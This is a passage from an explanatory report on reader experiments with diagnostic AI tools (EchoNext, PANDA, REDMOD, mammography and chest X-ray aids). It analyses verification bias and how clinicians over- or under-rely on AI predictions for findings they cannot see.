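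That sensitivity figure is too high because half of the flagged patients had a scan but only about one in six of the others did, so most missed cases would have gone undetected. If the unscanned patients in each group were as likely to have a weak ventricle as the scanned ones, there were about 157 cases among the flagged patients and 139 among the rest. Sensitivity then falls to 53%, specificity rises from 88% to 95%, and the likelihood ratio of an alert rises from about 6 to 11. Clinicians probably scanned the patients who worried them most, so the true number of missed cases may be lower than 139, by an unknown amount.

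Statisticians call this partial verification bias, and the tutorial *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) treats it as a missing-data problem. The bias can be just as large outside AI. In *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a study of ultrasound screening for rheumatic heart disease, correcting for it lowered sensitivity from 79% to 56% and raised the likelihood ratio from 7.5 to 15.

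Thao and colleagues faced the same gap in their cost analysis and assumed that 33.8% of the flagged but unscanned patients had a weak ventricle, a figure taken from earlier validation studies. Scans had found one in only 23% of the flagged patients whom clinicians chose to examine, and the patients they did not scan were probably at lower risk.

The remedy is to scan a random sample of the patients whom the tool cleared. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) reports simulations of such a design in 162 scenarios. Estimates of sensitivity that accounted for the sampling were within about half a percentage point of the true value. The method fails if the chance of being checked depends on the disease itself, for instance because sicker patients are more likely to come back for the test. At the rate in the EAGLE trial, a hospital would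 also have to scan almost 80 cleared patients to find one missed case.

Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on when it is checked. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role in Diagnosing Heart Failure* reports that patients with a false alarm from the 2019 model had about four times the later risk of a weak ventricle. A physician who dismissed such an alert after the scan was right that week, but a researcher who looks at the same record five years later might count her as wrong. Forecasts cannot be fully checked until the period they cover has passed, so Beth Israel Deaconess cannot compare even its first five-year breast cancer scores with a full five years of outcomes before 2031.

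## Reader experiments on findings the readers could not detect

In a reader study, clinicians interpret cases with and without AI, and researchers score both sets of answers. The researchers choose cases whose outcomes they already know, so they can score the answers without waiting. Such experiments are common for findings that readers can see, but only a few have tested hidden findings. EchoNext's developers ran the one closest to the situation of the physician with the ordinary-looking ECG.

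### Thirteen cardiologists and EchoNext

Poterucha, Jing and colleagues published the experiment in *Nature* in July 2025. Thirteen cardiologists made 3,200 ECG readings, half with EchoNext's result and half without, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. In each reading, they judged whether the patient had structural heart disease. Apart from any EchoNext result, they had only the ECG. JUCM's *AI Model Expands ECG's Diagnostic Potential* points out that they lacked the medical history and physical examination they would normally have.

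The cardiologists were right 64.0% of the time alone and 69.2% of the time with the AI result, while EchoNext alone was right 77.3% of the time. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) reports that the cardiologists with AI had a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 72.4%, compared with 72.6% and 80.7% for EchoNext alone. Some accounts, including the hospital's own, give 77% as the share of heart problems that EchoNext found, but that share is its sensitivity, 72.6%.

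Both EchoNext's figures and those of the cardiologists using it imply that about 42% of the readings concerned a patient with structural heart disease. This share can be calculated because accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of patients with and without the disease. In 1,000 such readings, EchoNext would find 305 of the 420 diseased patients and raise 112 false alarms. The cardiologists using it would find 272 and raise 160 false alarms.

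The aided cardiologists missed more disease than EchoNext did and also raised more false alarms, so they did worse even if the two errors are not weighted equally, as they are in accuracy. Greater caution about calling disease can't by itself explain the shortfall, because it would have raised their specificity, and their specificity was lower too.

The cardiologists therefore gained about 5 of the 13 percentage points of accuracy they would have gained by always copying EchoNext's answer. By the override formula, a clinician using a tool that is right 77.3% of the time would be right 69.2% of the time if she overrode about 15% of its answers at random.

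Cardiologists can read something from an ECG, so their overrides were probably better than random, in which case they must have overridden more answers than if they had chosen at random. Suppose they were twice as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. To end up at 69.2% accuracy, they would have to override 31% of the answers. In 1,000 readings, they would fix 115 wrong answers and make 196 right answers wrong. To keep accuracy unchanged, they would have to be 3.4 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

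We can also estimate how often the cardiologists switched to EchoNext's answer when it differed from their own. Suppose each cardiologist first forms the opinion she would have had alone, and that when EchoNext disagrees, she decides whether to switch without any idea which answer is right. Her accuracy would then rise in proportion to how often she switches, from 64.0% if she never does to 77.3% if she always does. A score of 69.2% means that she switched in 39% of the disagreements and kept her own opinion in 61%. EchoNext must have been right in most of the disagreements, since it was right more often overall, so on this estimate the main problem was under-reliance.

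The cardiologists' training gave them a reason to doubt the tool. In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), Pierre Elias says medical school taught him that an ECG cannot show heart failure or valve disease. He has read more than 10,000 ECGs and says he cannot see what the model detects. Cardiologists with the same training may have trusted an ordinary-looking ECG over the tool's alert.

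Still, the cardiologists could detect some structural heart disease without help. Their accuracy was somewhat higher than the roughly 58% they would have scored by answering "no disease" every time. Some of the conditions, such as a thickened ventricle, can leave signs on an ECG that cardiologists learn to recognize. According to AJMC, EchoNext was 77% accurate on both clinically normal and abnormal ECGs, while the cardiologists were 69% accurate on the normal ones and 62% on the abnormal ones. The gap was smaller on the normal ECGs, perhaps because fewer of those patients were ill and "no disease" was more often the right answer.

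The experiment also included only thirteen cardiologists. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy with the tool runs from 66.9% to 71.4%, about as wide as 1,600 independent readings would give. It probably leaves out most of the variation between cardiologists, so a different thirteen might have scored outside it. Poterucha and colleagues did not explain why the cardiologists were less accurate than the tool they were using, and wrote that the result "warrants further exploration".

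### Pancreatic cancer on CT without contrast

Radiologists normally look for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken with contrast dye, which makes a tumour stand out from the tissue around it. Without the dye, the two look much alike. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) write in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* that identifying the cancer on non-contrast scans has "long been considered impossible". They trained a program, PANDA, to do it using scans from 3,208 patients at a Shanghai centre. A radiologist outlined the tumours on contrast scans, and software transferred each outline to the same patient's non-contrast scan. As with EchoNext, the labels came from a test that shows more than the program's input does.

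To compare PANDA with people, Cao and colleagues gave 291 scans taken without contrast to 33 readers from 12 institutions: 11 pancreas specialists, 11 general radiologists and 11 residents (doctors in training). Of the patients, 108 had pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the deadliest kind of pancreatic tumour, 67 had another lesion and 116 had a healthy pancreas. The readers knew each patient's age and sex, and that disease was more common in the set than usual, but not how common. At least a month later, they read the same scans again with PANDA's probabilities for each diagnosis and its outline of any lesion.

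The table gives the averages, which follow from PANDA's own results and the differences that Cao and colleagues report.

| | Readers alone | Readers with PANDA | PANDA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, sensitivity | 58.5% | 79.0% | 92.6% |
| Cancer, specificity | 91.0% | 94.1% | 97.3% |
| Cancer, accuracy | 78.9% | 88.5% | 95.5% |
| Any lesion, sensitivity | 80.2% | 88.7% | 94.9% |
| Any lesion, specificity | 93.2% | 98.5% | 100% |

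The readers' accuracy at identifying cancer improved by about 58% of what they could have gained by copying PANDA. The cardiologists using EchoNext achieved 39% of their possible gain. Readers who copied PANDA but overrode about 8% of its answers at random would have had the same result. Those who did not specialise in the pancreas improved most. Some residents had found only 17% to 35% of the cancers when working alone, but with PANDA's help the residents came close to the specialists.

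Some of that improvement may come from practice. All the readers did the unaided session first, so anything they learned from the scans in that session counts as a benefit of the AI.

These readers may have followed their tool more than the cardiologists did because PANDA outlined the suspected tumour on the scan. An ECG tool cannot do the same for ejection fraction, which has no location on the ECG. A radiologist who looks inside the outline may notice a faint edge or a widened duct that she had missed, and can then check the finding herself instead of taking it on trust. Cao and colleagues showed the outline and the probabilities together, so their experiment cannot separate their effects.

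Chest CTs often stop partway down the pancreas, so a tumour may lie outside the scanned area. PANDA flagged 75% of patients whose cancer lay wholly outside it, using other signs of the disease such as a dilated pancreatic duct. A radiologist could look at the duct on such a scan but could not confirm the tumour.

Radiologists also seem able to recognise many of PANDA's mistakes. Cao and colleagues ran it on the scans of 16,420 consecutive hospital patients, and it raised 156 false alarms. On review, 80 of these turned out to be other disease in or near the pancreas, and radiologists found 70 of the remaining 76 easy to rule out. This is encouraging because if radiologists can dismiss most false alarms by looking at the scan, the alarms they can't dismiss deserve more weight. The evidence would be stronger if the same radiologists had also tried to rule out the true alarms without knowing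 which were which, since they might have found some of those easy to dismiss too.

In another experiment, 15 pancreas specialists at the Shanghai centre read contrast scans of the same 291 patients. On average they correctly identified 79.6% of the cancers, only slightly more than the mixed group of 33 readers had identified on non-contrast scans with PANDA's help. They noticed a lesion in 92.0% of the patients who had one. A contrast scan is an obvious way to check a PANDA alert, but at that rate a specialist would still miss about one lesion in 12. A clear contrast scan therefore makes the alert less likely to be right but does not prove it wrong.

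### A large gap in sensitivity and a small one in AUC

More recent results look even worse for unaided readers. In June 2026, Takeru Yamaguchi and colleagues at Kobe University published AI models for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT with and without contrast. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Enhance Non-Contrast and Contrast-Enhanced CT Detection of Pancreatic Cancer?* that the model for scans without contrast found 84% of the cancers, while six physicians working without AI found 53.4% on average. For tumours of 2 cm or less, which surgeons have the best chance of curing, the model found 86% and the physicians 41.1%.

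The AUCs were much closer, at 0.93 for the model and 0.91 for the physicians, so the physicians ranked the patients almost as well as the model did. The difference in sensitivity must come largely from how suspicious a scan had to look before the physicians called it cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI models match physicians in pancreatic cancer detection on CT* reports that the models had lower specificity than the readers, which fits this explanation. Physicians who lowered their threshold would find more of these cancers without AI, but they would also raise more false alarms. Lowering the threshold may help less with the smallest tumours, where the gap in sensitivity was widest.

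Many of these cancers therefore left signs that a radiologist could see. *Deep Learning Detection of Direct and Indirect Imaging Findings Associated with Pancreatic Cancer*, the Kobe paper, describes models for detecting masses as well as shrunken tissue and a narrowed or widened duct. In one published example, an 81-year-old woman with a swollen abdomen had an early cancer. Her scan without contrast showed no mass, but her pancreatic duct was narrowed and dilated. If a program marks the duct, a radiologist can look at it and judge for herself.

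Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the physicians' performance with the models' but never let the physicians use a model. Their comparison shows how much the models could help, but it does not measure how much of that help a radiologist would accept.

### Flags on scans where no tumour is visible yet

REDMOD, a Mayo Clinic model, looks for pancreatic cancer before a mass is visible. Its developers collected CT scans that radiologists had read as clear between three months and three years before the patients were diagnosed with the cancer. The model finds the pancreas, measures 40 features of its texture, and produces a risk score. The developers designed it to assess the whole gland because these scans have no visible lesion to outline (Hall, 2026, *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection*), so a flag does not show the radiologist where to look.

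The test set contained 63 such patients and 430 controls. According to the abstract of *Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the cancer patients a median of 475 days before diagnosis, while radiologists identified 38.9%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, REDMOD flagged 68.0% and the radiologists identified 23.0%. The two radiologists each had three years of practice after residency, and BMJ Group, the study's publisher, describes them as experienced.

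The radiologists raised far fewer false alarms than REDMOD. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* gives their specificity as 92.2%, against 81.1% for REDMOD. Their likelihood ratio for a positive call was therefore 0.389/0.078, or about 5, while REDMOD's was 0.730/0.189, or about 3.9. A radiologist's suspicion was slightly stronger evidence of cancer than a flag from REDMOD, but REDMOD missed fewer cancers. If the cancers had been truly invisible, the radiologists would have flagged patients and controls equally often, so something in the scans guided them, even if it was not a mass.

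REDMOD flags about 19% of people without the cancer. In the test set, it produced roughly 81 false alarms and 46 true ones. If a clinic scanned 10,000 people at raised risk, of whom 1% had a hidden cancer, REDMOD would flag 73 of the 100 with cancer and about 1,870 of the others, so about one flag in 27 would be correct.

Clinicians have no established way to follow up the other 26. Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, said in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* that mammography and lung screening have established imaging steps for resolving borderline findings, but that there are none yet for AI-flagged pancreases. He suggests closer surveillance, molecular imaging, or endoscopic ultrasound with a tissue sample.

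Each of these has a difficulty. A doctor taking a tissue sample needs to know where to put the needle, but REDMOD assesses the gland as a whole, so a clean sample may have come from the wrong spot. Doctors can also run REDMOD on a second scan. It gave the same answer on 90% to 92% of repeat scans, which its developers count as a strength, but if its false alarms are as stable as its correct ones, a second flag adds little to the first. For many patients, only waiting may show whether the flag was right, which makes it more like a forecast than like EchoNext's alert about a ventricle that is weak now.

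The study also did not test what radiologists do with a flag. Goenka expects that in practice they will write their reports as usual while the program separately produces a risk score, which will inform the next step without dictating it. No one would then have to confirm the flag by looking at the scan, but someone would still have to decide whether a patient with a normal report and a high score needs a needle biopsy of the pancreas. Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* describes a trial called AI-PACED, which uses the model on people with newly developed diabetes and other risk factors and will measure false alarms and patients' outcomes.

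There is reason to wait for its results, because the accuracy reported for such models has varied. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection*, a review, describes an earlier model by Mukherjee and colleagues for the same kind of scan, which reached an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for radiologists. REDMOD, from another study led by Mukherjee, reached 0.82 on a larger, independent set of scans.

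### Pathologists and predictions from stained slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue, coloured with two standard dyes, under a microscope. Programs can now use the same slides to predict some tumour properties that normally require a laboratory test. The best-developed example is microsatellite instability, a sign that the tumour cannot repair its DNA properly. Tumours with this property often respond to immunotherapy. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies that found these predictions had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 86%. Predictions of mutations in the gene *KRAS* are not yet good enough for clinical use.

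Programs can predict whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97 according to *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*. In melanoma, programs have predicted mutations in the gene *BRAF* with 75% to 85% accuracy. *From Slide to Insight* describes such uses as still investigational.

There seem to be no published experiments measuring whether pathologists who received one of these predictions followed it. One likely reason is that the laboratory can usually test tissue from the same tumour, so the pathologist does not have to choose between the program and her own judgement. Suppose 15% of tumours have microsatellite instability. With the pooled figures, a positive prediction raises the probability to about 53% and a negative one lowers it to about 2%. At 53%, a doctor would want the laboratory result before giving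 immunotherapy. Deciding whether 2% is low enough to skip the test is harder, and depends more on the test's price than on anything she can see in the slide.

Reader studies in pathology instead cover diagnoses that pathologists already make by eye. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) reports one with 3,824 readings of breast tissue. Each pathologist worked both with and without a program called BRAVE, four weeks apart. The researchers randomised the order, which avoids the practice problem in the PANDA study. With the program's probability score and a heatmap of the slide, the pathologists were more accurate, more confident and faster. The well-known experiments with ophthalmologists and dermatologists also mostly concern diseases that these specialists diagnose by looking.

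Pathologists can see the difference between two kinds of liver cancer in tissue, unlike the findings in the EchoNext and PANDA experiments. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* reports that Kiani and colleagues asked 11 pathologists to tell the two apart. Their accuracy averaged 89.8% alone and 91.4% with a program whose own accuracy was 84.2% on an independent test set. The gain was small and not statistically significant across all 11, but the pathologists using the program scored higher than either the program or pathologists working alone. This is possible when readers can recognise some of the program's errors in the tissue. The cardiologists using EchoNext and the radiologists using PANDA scored between their own unaided result and the AI's, as one would expect of readers who mostly cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong.

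### Readers who cannot order a scan

In all these experiments the reader has to say whether the disease is present, whereas in a clinic she has to decide what to do next. Among the patients whom EchoNext cleared in the cardiologists' test, about 20% had structural heart disease. A cardiologist who believes that a patient has a 20% chance of disease is right to answer "no disease" in an experiment, but she is also right to order an echocardiogram in a clinic. If she sees an alert, thinks the trace looks normal and puts the chance of disease at 40%, she will again answer "no disease". That counts as overriding the alert, although with a real patient she would have followed it and ordered the scan. The estimate that cardiologists kept their own opinion in 61% of disagreements therefore doesn't measure how many alerts they would ignore at work.

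How far a reader should trust the program's cancer calls also depends on the share of patients who have the disease. In the PANDA reader study, where 37% of the patients had pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, about 95% of the program's cancer calls were right. Among the 16,420 consecutive patients, 44 had that cancer and 56% of the calls were right. Cao and colleagues estimate that only about 10% would be right in the general adult population, even with an upgraded version that raises fewer false alarms. A radiologist who learned from the experiment to trust nearly all of PANDA's cancer calls would be wrong about most of them in a screening programme.

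A reader might still be right to act on such predictions. If one in ten follow-up examinations finds a cancer, Cao and colleagues estimate that the ten examinations needed to find one would cost roughly $1,300 to $1,700 in Shanghai. They note that mammography has a positive predictive value of only 4.4%. An experiment that scores diagnoses cannot measure whether follow-up is worthwhile, because it gives no credit for sending a healthy patient for a sensible test.

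Readers' mistakes in an experiment don't affect patients, and it is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. In practice, a radiologist who fears missing a cancer might follow up flags that she would have dismissed in a study. But if she has to arrange every follow-up herself on a busy day, she might dismiss more of them.

Patients also affect whether a prediction is confirmed. In the records of the 16,420 patients, PANDA detected 26 lesions that doctors had missed at the first visit. Doctors had already found eight of them during later care, and Cao and colleagues invited the remaining patients for an MRI scan. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, only one patient came, a 57-year-old, and surgeons removed a 1.5 cm tumour.

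## Reader experiments with wrong advice, and the role of expertise

EchoNext and PANDA were right far more often than wrong, and their users saw only the errors the systems happened to make. Other researchers have deliberately given readers wrong advice to see who catches it. Nearly all of these experiments use findings that a skilled reader can see, so they measure how well skill protects against a bad suggestion. A physician has no such skill with a finding she cannot see. Treating her as even less skilled than the weakest reader in these experiments works for some of the results but not others.

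### Planted errors in mammograms

In the best-known experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale doctors use to categorise breast images and decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

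The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The last column is the average of the first two, weighted by the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions.

| | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Copying every suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

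Radiologists' experience had almost no effect on their accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large effect when it was wrong. Even the very experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that this group averaged more than 15 years in practice.

The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying the tool's suggestions. They misread about a fifth of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and correctly read about a fifth of those with a wrong one, which is roughly what random overrides would produce. By the override formula, someone who randomly overrides 20% of the answers from a 70% accurate tool scores 62%. The match is only approximate because the formula assumes yes-or-no answers and BI-RADS has several categories. The very experienced radiologists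 were about 2.6 times as likely to be right when the suggestion was wrong as to be wrong when it was right. The break-even ratio for a 70% accurate tool is 2.3, so they scored about one percentage point higher than they would have by copying.

These figures do not apply directly to clinical practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly without one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that did measure accuracy without AI advice, and accuracy was lower when they received wrong recommendations.

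In a 2026 simulation published in *European Radiology*, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan had six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one BI-RADS category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible.

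When the wrong recommendation appeared before the radiologists had decided, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When it appeared afterwards, they abandoned a correct first impression for it in 61 of 180 readings (33.9%). The second result is more troubling because these radiologists had already read the image correctly. Committing to an answer first is a common proposal for preventing automation bias, but it hardly helped here.

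When the shifted recommendation came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%) and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%), a difference of seven readings between two pairs of people. Heatmaps roughly halved the errors across the whole group. Half of the mammograms showed cancer and nearly a third of the recommendations were wrong, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists follow wrong recommendations in ordinary screening.

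Planted errors may differ from the mistakes a real tool makes, so Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham used a commercial program's actual errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026). Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with the program. On 14 cases where the program had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the program. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on slightly fewer spots per second, and for slightly less time.

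The program's false alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms that the program had marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. One likely reason is that each mark came with a suspicion score out of 100. On one normal mammogram, the program showed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had raised a false alarm on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The marks were errors, but a score of 35 may have reassured readers who were already suspicious. Cancers that the program missed had no mark, so readers saw no score for them.

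### Radiologists and physicians from other fields

Participants differed more in expertise in an experiment on chest X-rays. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and advice, which was wrong for two of the patients. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI system and others it came from an experienced radiologist.

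Each physician received wrong advice on two cases. Among the radiologists, 27.5% got both wrong and 28.3% got both right, compared with 41.7% and 17.3% of the other physicians. The rest got one right, so on average the radiologists were right despite wrong advice in about 50% of cases and the other physicians in about 38%. With correct advice, accuracy was higher by about 40 percentage points among the radiologists and 38 among the others. The radiologists were more accurate with either kind of advice, but the quality of the advice affected them just as much.

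Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", which suggests a personal trait, but two cases are too few to show that. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of being misled each time, about 25% would be wrong both times and about 25% would be right both times, which is close to what happened. That may be why nothing the researchers measured about the physicians predicted who was susceptible.

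The physicians also rated the quality of the advice. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 of a point lower, so they were less suspicious of it. The radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested only correct advice in a follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. Marking the relevant spot on the X-ray raised the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 points, which brought them level with the radiologists. The radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be chance. The non-specialists seem to have been able to see enough to use good advice once they knew where to look. A notice of low ejection fraction comes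 with no spot to look at, so it cannot help a non-specialist in this way.

Expertise protects best when the tool makes a mistake that specialists recognise, because they can explain the error and dismiss it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in weakened arteries, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's false alarms were anatomical variants, such as a funnel-shaped widening where a branch leaves an artery. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

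*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found a similar difference. Participants first answered without AI feedback. Incorrect feedback then lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

Language models can also supply an argument for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases with help from OpenAI models. GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right in 76% of cases. The older GPT-4o worked from the images and was right in 27%. The researchers also scored the quality of the rationale each model gave for its diagnoses.

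Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion, but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). For example, if a less expert reader accepted half of the wrong suggestions, a more expert one would accept about 35% of them.

One case was a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and its rationale scored four out of five for a careful description of the lump's edges and how it took up contrast dye. The correct diagnosis was a different tumour, arising from the lining of the lung, but four of five readers accepted the model's suggestion. A reader who knows both tumours can judge whether the features in the rationale distinguish them. An expert's advantage here came from knowing what the features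 mean, and the expert could use that knowledge only because the rationale described things in the image.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Experiments with planted errors detect over-reliance well but under-reliance poorly, because a reader who ignores the tool does well whenever it is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues instead gave 227 radiologists the actual output of an existing model, including its errors. The radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 Stanford patients, with or without the model's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Beforehand, they saw 50 examples of the model's output and had to answer questions about it correctly.

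The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its probabilities with the radiologists' readings would have reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the model's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to the model's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy slightly.

In the updating model described earlier, where the ideal weights are both 1, these radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.87 to their own. AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8 (10^0.26). The same weight would reduce the likelihood ratio of an AI-ECG alert from 4 to 1.4. A physician who starts from a 20% chance of a weak ventricle would then raise it to about 26%, when the evidence justifies 50%.

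Their other mistake, double counting, explains why AI help could make them less accurate. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 70%, and the model then reports 40%. She should probably lower her estimate, because the model examined the same shadow and gave a lower probability. But if only 20% of patients have the disease, 40% on its own is evidence for it, so she would raise her estimate if she treated the model's result as independent of what she saw. In about a fifth of the assessments, the radiologist should have moved her estimate in the opposite direction from the one the AI's result suggested on its own, and in those assessments the AI made her less accurate.

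The benefits and harms of showing radiologists the AI's predictions cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the model gave a finding a very low probability, and got worse when the probability was in the middle range. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, but got worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

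If hospitals could predict which radiologists would benefit from the tool, they could give it only to them. Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such predictors in data from this experiment, but years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, earlier use of AI tools and unaided performance all predicted the effect of AI poorly. When skill and benefit were measured on the same X-rays, regression to the mean made the weaker radiologists seem to gain most. Someone who does badly on a set of X-rays partly through bad luck will tend to do better on a second reading, with or without help.

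That result is compatible with the one from Dratsch and colleagues. Experience helps radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but they also benefit less from right ones because they would often have been right anyway. Either effect could be larger, and the other evidence is mixed. In a study of brain MRI, a language model helped novices most and expert neuroradiologists only marginally, according to AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* (2026).

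Older software for marking suspicious spots on mammograms could make the best readers miss more of the difficult cancers. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 readers and 180 mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 weaker readers on the easier cancers, most of which it had detected, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers on the difficult ones. Readers who can find cancers that the software misses may overlook them if they rely on it.

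### Low skill and no skill

These results are a reasonable guide to how well clinicians would choose which AI answers to override when the finding is hidden. The less the readers could see, the worse they chose, and the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment did little better than chance. A physician who has only a trace in which the finding is invisible should do no better. The evidence is mixed on how often clinicians would override the tool.

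Students, junior radiologists and physicians outside their own field all followed wrong advice more than experts did, so clinicians who cannot see a finding at all might follow wrong advice the most. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias grows as AI output becomes harder to verify.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast imaging simulation with residents, gives a more specific reason. The residents assigned each image a BI-RADS category and chose what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases where they had the category right, they still changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate. They chose the right management with a wrong category in only 4.3% of evaluations. The residents mostly kept their own view on the category, which they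 could check against the image, and deferred to the AI more often on the risk, which they could not check. Clinicians cannot check any part of an alert about a hidden finding.

Clinicians might be sceptical of AI predictions for findings they cannot detect at all, because having no skill at a task feels different from having little skill. A junior radiologist who cannot see what the AI has marked knows that a senior colleague might, so she has a reason to defer to the AI. A cardiologist looking at a normal ECG has read thousands of them and has no sense of missing anything. Her experience makes her confident in her reading, even though she can't tell the ejection fraction from the ECG any better than a novice could.

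Confidence of that kind makes people keep their answers. In the chest-imaging study by Song and colleagues, more confident readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions, according to AuntMinnie. Keeping an answer is sensible when confidence is correlated with accuracy, as it was in the experiment with wrong advice on chest X-rays, where both groups of physicians were more confident in diagnoses that were correct. With a hidden finding, confidence and accuracy are no longer correlated.

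Clinicians may also be more willing to overrule AI than a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed each mammogram after a first opinion from either AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI rather than a person. The second readers could see the mammograms, so skill must account for many of the corrections. They still dismissed a few of the AI's correct detections, and a clinician who was equally willing to overrule AI but could not see the finding would reject right and wrong answers alike.

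The data suggest that specialists working in their own field will be sceptical of AI predictions. The most direct evidence is the EchoNext experiment, in which the cardiologists kept their own opinion in an estimated 61% of disagreements. This is consistent with the low weight that radiologists gave to AI probabilities. Radiologists using PANDA accepted more help, but they had an outline to look at. Clinicians who do not think of themselves as expert readers, such as an emergency physician or a family doctor who receives EchoNext's notice, seem more likely to defer to the AI, because they more closely resemble the internal and emergency physicians in the X-ray experiment. Both predictions are extrapolations, because there seem to be no published experiments that planted false alerts for a hidden finding and counted how many clinicians followed them.

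The specialists' scepticism should do less harm with hidden findings than it did with chest X-rays. A cardiologist who learns almost nothing from the ECG trace has little information to double-count, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that underweighting the AI's prediction does not by itself cancel the benefit of seeing it. Consistent with this, the cardiologists gained about five points of accuracy from EchoNext, while the radiologists gained nothing on average from a model that was also more accurate than most of them.

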